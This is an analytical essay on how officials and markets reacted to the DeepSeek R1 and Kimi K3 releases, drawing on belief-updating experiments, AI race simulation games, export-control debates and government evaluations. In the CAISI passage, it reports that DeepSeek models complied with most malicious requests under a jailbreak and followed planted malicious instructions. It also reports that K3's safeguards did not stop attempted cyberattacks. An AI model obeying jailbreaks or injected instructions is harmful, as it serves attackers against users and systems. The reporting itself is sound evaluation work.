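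The participants in all these experiments had little to lose, and people might take more care when more money is at stake. To check this, Augenblick and colleagues studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events and roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They could not know the right prices, so they compared how much the implied probabilities moved with how much uncertainty fell. If a probability goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and back to 0.3, it has moved a lot, but uncertainty is no lower than when it started. This can happen by chance, but if it happens too often across many events, people are overreacting.

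In both markets, probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak. In the options market, the excess disappeared or reversed in the final two weeks, when news was strong. Higher stakes therefore do not seem to remove either error, though prices also reflect how much risk traders will accept. In the card experiments, practice reduced both errors, and people who did well on a short reasoning test made smaller errors. Experienced analysts may therefore do better than the formula predicts.

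People also misjudge which evidence is worth buying. In a March 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before guessing which deck the cards came from. Participants bought too many cards when each was weak evidence and too few when each was strong evidence. An official with the same habit would order too many quick benchmark runs and too few long trials on practical tasks.

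Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people with the same information underreacted when they judged a present state but overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. After a rival releases a model, officials have to judge how good it is and forecast when the rival will overtake them. They could be too slow to accept that the model is good and still expect too much of the next one.

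A new AI model is also much harder to interpret than a playing card. Someone judging a model has to consider which test results its developer chose to publish, whether the questions had leaked, and how much computing power the model used. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and signals are noisy. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) adds that people who neglect several features of the evidence at once may overreact to strong signals as well as weak ones. The formula may therefore predict too little overreaction for AI releases.

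### What players do when a rival is ahead

The experiments measure what people believe, or at most small bets on those beliefs. Simulation games can show what people might do once they think a rival is winning. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

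Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn covers about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort without knowing the other teams' choices. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. Teams that deploy the most advanced AI also roll to find out whether it is safe.

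Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The hosts included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, university courses and student groups. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people are worried about AI risk. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance. The paper's list of hosts includes no government, though it describes three hosts only as "other".

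In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In one example, China and its technology company learn from published research or spying that Alphabet is pursuing the most advanced AI, and they launch a cyberattack to halt the project or steal the results. Stealing AI models and research secrets was among the most common moves across all the games. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

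Other teams tried to negotiate, but usually so late that they could not reach a satisfactory agreement. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, they often broke the agreement. Some players paused development earlier, and those games often went better. But no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although many players already knew about the risks and the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

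The games are much weaker evidence than the experiments about how often people behave in these ways. The phrase "quite a few" gives no exact number, and the facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided what happened in it and drew the lessons from it. They deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and gave each team its own conditions for victory. A desperate attack near the end is also more attractive in a game, because the players do not have to live with the consequences.

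The games also don't show whether players are too easily alarmed. In the paper's examples, the rival is pursuing the technology, so attacking it may be reckless but is not a response to a false alarm. Designers could test this by giving some groups a true report of a rival's breakthrough and others a false one, with evidence of the same quality, and letting both spend resources to check it. The existing games do show that people who know a lot about AI can persuade themselves within an afternoon to attack a rival.

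### One striking release and a steady trend

After a single striking AI release, officials are more likely to overreact than to underreact. Public test scores are noisy, and Chinese models have lagged behind American ones by a varying amount since 2023 without catching up. These conditions resemble the noisy, stable ones in which Massey and Wu's students were most prone to see a change that had not happened. Officials will also be forecasting what the rival does next, which makes overreaction even more likely.

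This prediction is weaker when the evidence is better. A score that is twice as likely when the rival is close as when it is not has a ratio of 2, slightly above the 1.8 mark, so people will probably give it about the right weight. When officials have several such scores, they are more likely to err by treating related results as independent than by overrating each one.

People are more likely to underreact to a steady trend. Bastianello and Imas report more underreaction when changes in a series persist than when they soon fade. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength. Suppose six monthly tests, with independent errors, each give a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the rival is close as if it is not. Together, the six results are about 11 times as likely if the rival is close, which should raise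 an official's probability that it is close from 0.3 to 0.83. By the formula, an official who treats all six as one strong piece of evidence would reach only 0.71, and probably less because the evidence comes in six parts.

If an official revised the estimate after every test, it might instead end up slightly too high, at 0.86, because each result is weak on its own. Writing down a new estimate each month could therefore prevent most of the underreaction, while causing a much smaller overreaction.

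## DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and competitive programming. A week later, the American chip designer Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). Much of the information that alarmed investors had been public for a month.

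### Scores and price

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1, which it previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model. The researchers first built a prototype by giving the company's existing model, V3, problems whose answers a computer could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for that problem. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make R1 itself, the researchers went back to V3 and trained it in several stages, beginning with edited examples of the prototype's reasoning.

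| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 2,029 rating | 2,061 rating |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek measured R1's scores itself and took o1's from OpenAI's reports, but anyone could download R1 and check its scores. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking based on people's votes on anonymous answers and adjusted for writing style. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. A careful reader had good reason to think R1 was near the frontier in mathematics, but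 much less reason to think so about practical work.

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. This 27-fold difference is weak evidence about the companies' costs, because DeepSeek may have taken a thin profit margin and OpenAI a large one.

### What the $5.6 million left out

Many news reports said that R1 had cost less than $6 million to train, but that figure was for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 by the same method, a figure DeepSeek published only in September 2025. The total for R1 is therefore about $5.87 million, still under $6 million.

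The reported cost covered much less than many readers assumed, because it excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) cites outside estimates of about $100 million with these included. The lower figure helps estimate what a company that already has the chips and knows the method would spend to repeat the work, while the higher one is a better guide to the cost of building a company like DeepSeek.

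A fair comparison still shows a large saving. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips. At $2 per chip-hour, training Llama would have cost about $62 million.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that January that the saving was close to normal. Training costs were already falling about fourfold a year, he wrote, and V3 was also weaker than the best American models, which by his estimate accounted for another factor of two. V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as the best American models of a year earlier without breaking the trend. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. His trend also explains little of the elevenfold difference from Llama 3.1, which came out only five months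 before V3. At his rate, costs would fall by a factor of only about 1.8 in that time. Part of the remaining difference may be because Meta's model was unusually expensive to train.

### How much was new

DeepSeek had published most of the relevant information in stages before it released R1. It described R1's training method in February 2024 and much of V3's design that May. In November it released a preview of R1 and claimed it performed about as well as o1-preview in mathematics. In late December it published the V3 report, which gave the chips used and the training cost.

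When Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January, the cost figure was a month old and R1's scores had been available for a week. Goodrich notes that R1 took nearly a week to get wide attention in Western media. By then DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. The surprise arose mostly because people had overlooked available information, much as the CIA in 1949 failed to consider evidence that its own agents had collected.

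R1 did add some evidence. Before its release, an outsider could doubt whether DeepSeek's preview would lead to a finished model as good as o1. Afterwards, it was clear that a Chinese company could follow OpenAI's new approach within about four months of seeing it. Goodrich says Americans had thought they were two years ahead and now seemed to be only three to six months ahead. An official who had assigned one technically competent person to read DeepSeek's papers would have begun revising the two-year estimate in 2024.

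Some of this speed may have come from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in late January that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with its models, and Duesterberg, writing for the Hudson Institute, also pointed to allegations that DeepSeek had used illicitly acquired data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, but say they did not add such data intentionally. If distillation helped a great deal, R1 is weaker evidence that DeepSeek could overtake OpenAI, though still good evidence that it could follow closely.

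### The responses

| Date | Response | Connection with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| From late January 2025 | The US Navy, Texas, Taiwan, Australia and others restrict official use of DeepSeek | Direct, but about data security |
| 26 January | The investor Marc Andreessen calls R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" | Direct |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall 17% | Direct, together with V3's cost |
| 27 January | Sam Altman says OpenAI will bring forward some releases | Direct |
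| April | The US government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partial |
| July and August | The government agrees to license H20 sales | None stated |
| Reported June 2026 | The Commerce Department has held off blacklisting DeepSeek | None stated |

RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* (2025) gives two reasons for investors to sell: developers might need fewer chips than the market had assumed, and American AI companies faced stronger competition. The first reason was doubtful even then. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* points out that people often use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently. Cutting the computing power needed to train a model to a tenth reduces demand for chips only if developers do less than ten times as much training. Microsoft and Meta kept their spending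 plans, and share prices partly recovered that week.

Many people compared R1 to Sputnik, but the comparison was weak. *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, questioned it, and CSIS rejected it because DeepSeek still depended on American chips. RUSI added that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with far more computing power. The comparison was apt in one respect, because Sputnik was also better evidence of the rival's engineering skill than of how much it could build.

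CSIS also thought that the Chinese government had probably orchestrated R1's release, because three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models at about the same time. Its only evidence was the timing, and all four laboratories had an ordinary reason to publish before the Lunar New Year holiday. Goodrich describes DeepSeek as having no strong government ties, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier on the day of the release. State media then promoted R1 heavily, which Goodrich thinks served Beijing's interest in discouraging further export controls. Khrushchev had a similar interest in exaggerating his missiles, which outsiders could not inspect. With R1, outsiders could test the model themselves and had to rely on DeepSeek's claims only for the cost and the chips.

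The bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices were a response to R1's popularity more than its ability. Officials worried that the app sent users' data to China. This concern doesn't apply to a copy of R1 running on an agency's own servers, which need not send anything to China. In testimony to Congress about DeepSeek, the computer scientist Stoyanovich discussed privacy as a problem with language models in general.

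Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It is unclear which releases, if any, OpenAI moved up. It released the reasoning model o3-mini four days later, but it had announced that launch before R1 came out.

### The H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US government banned sales of the H800 there in October 2023. After R1's release, lawmakers from both parties asked the government to restrict the H20 as well. Goodrich explains that the H20 was too slow to fall under the existing limits but could move data in and out of memory quickly, which makes it good at running finished models. Reasoning models produce very long answers, so they need much more of this kind of computing. R1 was therefore a reason to rethink the H20 even for officials who were not surprised by DeepSeek's ability.

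R1 was not the only cause of the restriction. Reuters reported in January that officials had been discussing it since the Biden administration. When the government told Nvidia in April that it would need a licence, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. The debate had also given buyers time to prepare. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

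In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company it would get licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. None of these decisions followed from new evidence about DeepSeek.

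### What R1 showed about export controls

Some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Rush Doshi calls them "hypers" in *DeepSeek*, a Council on Foreign Relations roundup (Froman, 2025). They argued that DeepSeek had either obtained the restricted chips anyway or learned to manage without them, and that the controls were a mistake. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese companies to be creative with limited computing power, which made DeepSeek so efficient.

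The opposing camp, which Doshi called the "downplayers", suspected that DeepSeek had a secret supply of advanced chips and expected the controls to matter more as AI needed more computing power. Froman concluded that weakening the controls was premature and that the full facts might support strengthening them.

The timing of DeepSeek's purchases supports Froman. According to Goodrich, the company bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any controls on them. It could legally buy H800s from October 2022 until the government closed that loophole a year later. RUSI also says DeepSeek obtained its H800s before the rules changed.

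R1 therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the October 2023 rules were working. An official who thought there was a 50% chance that they were should have kept that estimate after the release, because DeepSeek already had its H800s and was about equally likely to produce R1 either way. R1 was much better evidence that the 2022 rules had been too loose. Goodrich thinks DeepSeek would have needed longer to train R1 if the government had blocked the H800 sooner.

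The two camps were also judging the controls by different standards. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues that V3 shows controls cannot completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. That is true, but controls can be worthwhile even if they only slow a rival down. Liang had said in 2024 that money was not DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." After R1's release, the company temporarily limited new registrations and blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thinks it probably lacked the chips to serve so many users.

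Later releases have not settled the question. In 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, a wider gap than Goodrich estimated in early 2025. The controls could have begun to work as DeepSeek's old chips became less adequate, or the two estimates could differ only because they used different methods.

### A government test eight months later

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, 36 weeks after R1's release. By then the government had restricted the H20 and then agreed to license it again. In the invented example, the decision-maker could wait only about seven weeks for a test.

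NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers R1, its May update, and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded parameters instead of using DeepSeek's own service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

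The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. GPT-5-mini, also an American model, matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was 12 times as likely as they were to follow malicious instructions planted in its task. These security flaws are good reasons not to use a model, but they are little evidence of how close its developer is to the frontier.

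CAISI later published R1's individual scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025):

| Test | R1 | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7% | 40.0% | 73.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 72.6% | 79.3% | 86.9% |

On science questions, CAISI's score for R1 was within about a point of the one DeepSeek reported, so DeepSeek had not inflated it. On software engineering, CAISI's score was only about half of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had guided the model through a fixed procedure, while CAISI had it work as an agent, so the gap is consistent with DeepSeek's admission that R1 had trouble using tools.

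Lutnick said the evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". That was a fair description of R1 compared with GPT-5, which came out almost seven months later. CAISI did not test o1 or any other American model from January 2025, so the evaluation could not show how far behind DeepSeek had been when R1 caused alarm. Testers could have started measuring this the day R1 came out, because its parameters were free to download.

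### Which responses the evidence justified

| Response | Can it be undone? | Was it justified on the evidence of the day? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling Nvidia shares | Yes, at the new price | Only partly, since the cost was old news and cheaper training need not reduce demand |
| Calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" | Only by persuading people otherwise | Yes as a warning about a shorter lead, no as a claim that China had overtaken |
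| Banning the app from official devices | Yes, at any time | Yes |
| Bringing releases forward | The schedule can change back, but lost testing time is gone | Commercially yes, but not if it meant less safety testing |
| Requiring licences for the H20 | Mostly | Yes, as a temporary hold |
| Licensing the H20 again | No, once the chips arrive | Not by anything learned about AI |
| Holding off the blacklisting | Yes, but not for goods bought in the meantime | Unclear |

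Banning H20 sales and allowing them both have some irreversible effects, as in Pindyck's pollution example. The ban led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could not sell elsewhere, and gave Chinese customers more reason to turn to domestic suppliers. But the government cannot recall chips after delivery. A short hold, if mistaken, would have been easier to correct than mistaken sales, and it would have been more useful in January, before the rush of orders, than in April.

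Nvidia expected the restriction to reduce its sales by about $8 billion in the three months to July. At that rate, a two-month hold would have delayed or prevented about $5 billion in sales. During the hold, government testers could have run R1 on H20s to measure how many users each chip could serve, which mattered most for the decision.

The proposed blacklisting is harder to judge because it was not really about R1's ability. In 2025 a committee from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the administration then held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's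 military and intelligence services. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) links the delay to a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

The pause also applied to other companies. An analyst quoted in 齐's *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (2026) said the US government had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. China's foreign ministry responded to the report of the pause by repeating its opposition to the list, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

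Delay may have been sensible if it preserved a valuable trade truce, and the government can still list DeepSeek at any time. A listing would also do less than it seems, because other rules already restrict sales of the best chips to any Chinese company, and nobody can withdraw the models DeepSeek has published. But the delay became riskier once Reuters reported it. The companies now know that a committee has approved their listing, so they have a reason to stock up on American supplies before it takes effect.

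## Kimi K3, July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked near or above the leading American models on several public tests. At first it was available only through Moonshot's service, but the company promised to publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) by 27 July. DeepSeek had published R1's weights on the day it released the model, whereas this time governments had eleven days' notice before the weights were due to be published, which nobody could undo. British and American testers published their first results seven days after K3's release.

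### What officials expected

The main official reference point was CAISI's (2026) spring estimate that DeepSeek V4 trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI found V4 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, while on DeepSeek's own figures V4 appeared level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly.

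V4 looked weakest on tests that a developer cannot easily prepare for. In three mathematics competitions, it came within three points of GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model. But on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI combined all its results using a method from school examinations that jointly estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. By those estimates, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 succeeds half the time.

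The eight-month figure was out of date by July. On 8 July CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and found it similar overall to an American model from the previous December, a lag of about six months. But CAISI did not publish the result until 17 July, the day after K3 came out. People who compared K3 with the eight-month figure were therefore surprised partly by progress that another Chinese company had already made.

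Britain's AISI had also found the gap narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the best open-weight models before K3 four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Rankings and a headline

K3 came first in users' votes on Arena for building the visible parts of websites, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest American models on general release. In Arena's broader text ranking, it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. It came third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index.

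Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relied mainly on the Arena rankings to declare the lead gone. Moonshot claimed less, saying that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" in a statement quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465*. Investors were calmer than they had been about R1. Nvidia's shares fell a little over 2% in a day, compared with 17% in January 2025.

K3's lower price also didn't always make it cheaper to use. Axios reported that its price was 40% lower than Opus 4.8's. But K3 takes many more steps, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that completing a set of office tasks cost more with K3 than with Opus 4.8.

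### From a ban to a threat of sanctions

By 20 July some officials were again pushing to keep Chinese models out of American companies, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. In 2025 the administration had considered four measures:

- adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List
- issuing a security advisory about them
- making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches
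- using supply-chain powers against open-weight models

Officials who did not want to hold back innovation had stopped all four, but some of those officials had since left. K3 strengthened the side that already wanted restrictions. It added much less to that side's main argument, that Chinese software is a security risk, because the argument would apply to a weak model too.

On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls and stealing American technology. He said Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bans from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan (2026), in *White House*). He also said it had distilled Fable through a "sophisticated internal platform" and kept changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Neither Moonshot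 nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that when covert distillation amounts to theft, sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* notes that Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as vital to open AI development. The threat was less credible because Stan had reported a month earlier that the administration was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List.

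In two days the public discussion had moved from banning a type of model to punishing particular conduct. Punishing conduct is a narrower response and needs different evidence. A test of K3's ability can help officials decide whether the model is dangerous, but it cannot show where Moonshot got its chips.

### The joint cyber test

On 23 July the two governments' testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards turning each one into a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

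| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

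The testers called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a route its designers had deliberately left open.

The small samples limit some results more than others. K3 produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, so its true success rate on similar tasks is probably below about 7%, far below the American models' 49%. But all 41 flaws were in one piece of software. One complete run in ten is weaker evidence, because a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce it.

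The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. That is the right comparison for judging how far behind Moonshot was, but it is less useful for judging how much K3 adds to the danger from criminals, who would normally have to get past those safeguards to use an American model.

K3 scored 0 against 20, but its lag in cyber ability was probably no more than about five months. CAISI had found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of an American model released in February, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2. A rival only a few months behind could still have missed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, which came in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

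### Estimates from six weeks to eleven months

Neither government estimated K3's overall lag in months, but others tried. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), finds the American models that scored just above and just below K3 and counts the months since their release. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, weighs benchmarks against users' reports. It also quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

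| Basis of the estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI's index (preliminary), nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI's index (preliminary), fitted trends | 6.1 |
| thezvi's judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Greenblatt's estimate, pretraining only | About 8 |
| Forecast for a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview | 11 |

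The eleven months run from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to March 2027, when the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index would reach the same score. The other figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. Someone preparing defences needs the forecast, because it estimates when a Chinese model will be able to do what only the best American ones can do now. In mid-July, defenders had about eight months left on that forecast, or about five if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend.

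K3 was better evidence of how capable Chinese models are than of how fast they are improving. Its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to thezvi, although it beat the trend on Artificial Analysis's index. The timing of releases also exaggerates each surprise. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every three months, and each is five months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. The gap grows to eight months before the next release, then drops back to five, so each new model looks like a leap even though the company isn't catching up.

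The gap that AISI measured may also have narrowed less than it seems. thezvi argues that AI now advances faster, so a gap of four to seven months in 2026 may represent about as much progress as a gap of six to ten months did in 2025.

### Why the measures disagreed

Moonshot chose which public scores to report. It published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work. None tested cyber skills, biology or very long documents, and the few that included mathematics were not very demanding. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test that Epoch AI ran itself, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

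The two indexes differ for a similar reason. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit K3. Epoch AI's index accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The Artificial Analysis index is probably a better guide to everyday usefulness, and Epoch AI's to whether a rival is close to the frontier on the hardest work.

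K3 did well on one private test, in which Artificial Analysis gave it office work such as spreadsheets and presentations, using files that no developer had seen. It scored 1,543, behind Fable 5's 1,574 but ahead of Sol's 1,501. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable would win about 54% of direct comparisons with K3. This is the best evidence that K3 was near the frontier at something companies pay for, and tuning for public tests cannot easily explain the result. But K3 took almost an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable.

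Users' experiences varied even more. Some ranked K3 with the two best American models. Others said that it did most of what they asked but left serious faults. One found its solution to a machine-learning design problem unworkable, though both American models had produced workable solutions. Few people had tested K3 thoroughly, because Moonshot's servers were overloaded and the company had paused new subscriptions. Clark, who is not a neutral judge because he co-founded Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 for benchmarks in ways that weakened its other abilities.

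K3 was therefore close to the frontier in web design and office work, but months behind in hard mathematics and writing exploits. An average across these areas is a poor basis for a decision about any one of them.

### What a week of waiting bought

CAISI had become much faster at publishing evaluations. Its evaluation of R1 came out 36 weeks after the model's release, while its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, took five weeks, according to NIST.

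In the invented example, once public scores have raised the probability to 46%, the test is worth 6.3, and each week of waiting adds 2.1 to the expected loss. A one-week test is therefore well worth waiting for but a five-week test is not, so testing quickly can matter more than testing thoroughly.

By the end of the week, officials had good evidence that K3 was a less dangerous attacker than the best American models. This evidence was fairly independent of what had caused the alarm, because the testers ran K3 themselves on a kind of task that Moonshot had not reported. It covered only cyber ability, so it could not settle the gap in general capability. Kratsios and Bessent did not wait for it, and one more day would not have strengthened their case. But an accusation is hard to take back, and theirs would have been stronger if they had waited until they could publish evidence of theft or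 smuggling.

### What publishing the weights made irreversible

Moonshot then published the weights and a technical report under its own licence, TechInformed reports. According to AISI, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor or ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can remove the remaining safeguards.

The deadline of 27 July mattered only for measures that depended on the weights staying private, such as asking Moonshot or the Chinese government to delay the release or improve safeguards first. Limits on chips and rules about what American agencies may buy would work just as well in August. An Entity List designation would lose some of its effect after the release, because people could get K3 without dealing with Moonshot, but it could still affect the company's supplies. So the approaching release was not a good reason to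 rush a ban.

A request for delay would have had little downside, even if Moonshot was likely to refuse. thezvi put the chance of regretting the release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a serious mistake at about 2%. The White House already had a voluntary programme to review models for 30 days before release, and Moonshot had not submitted K3. The public statements that week were about theft and chips, not about postponing the release.

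A delay would also have allowed a better test. AISI planned to run its full set of cyber tests once it could download K3, but by then the results could no longer affect the decision to publish. Testers can avoid this problem only if developers give them private access before publishing.

### The evidence of distillation

Kratsios did not publish proof that Moonshot had distilled Fable, and several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless. They also argued that distillation is not theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's models.

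A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the idea that the company had trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. scaling01 instead dates Fable's launch to early June, 37 days before K3. Even 37 days would be very little time to train a model this size from scratch, so Fable cannot explain most of K3's ability. But a developer can add another model's answers late in training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of collecting millions of exchanges with its models.

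K3's own output provides some circumstantial evidence. One user found that it identified itself as Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its written reasoning resembled Claude's. K3 could have learned some of this from Claude's answers on public websites, much as V3's training data had included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

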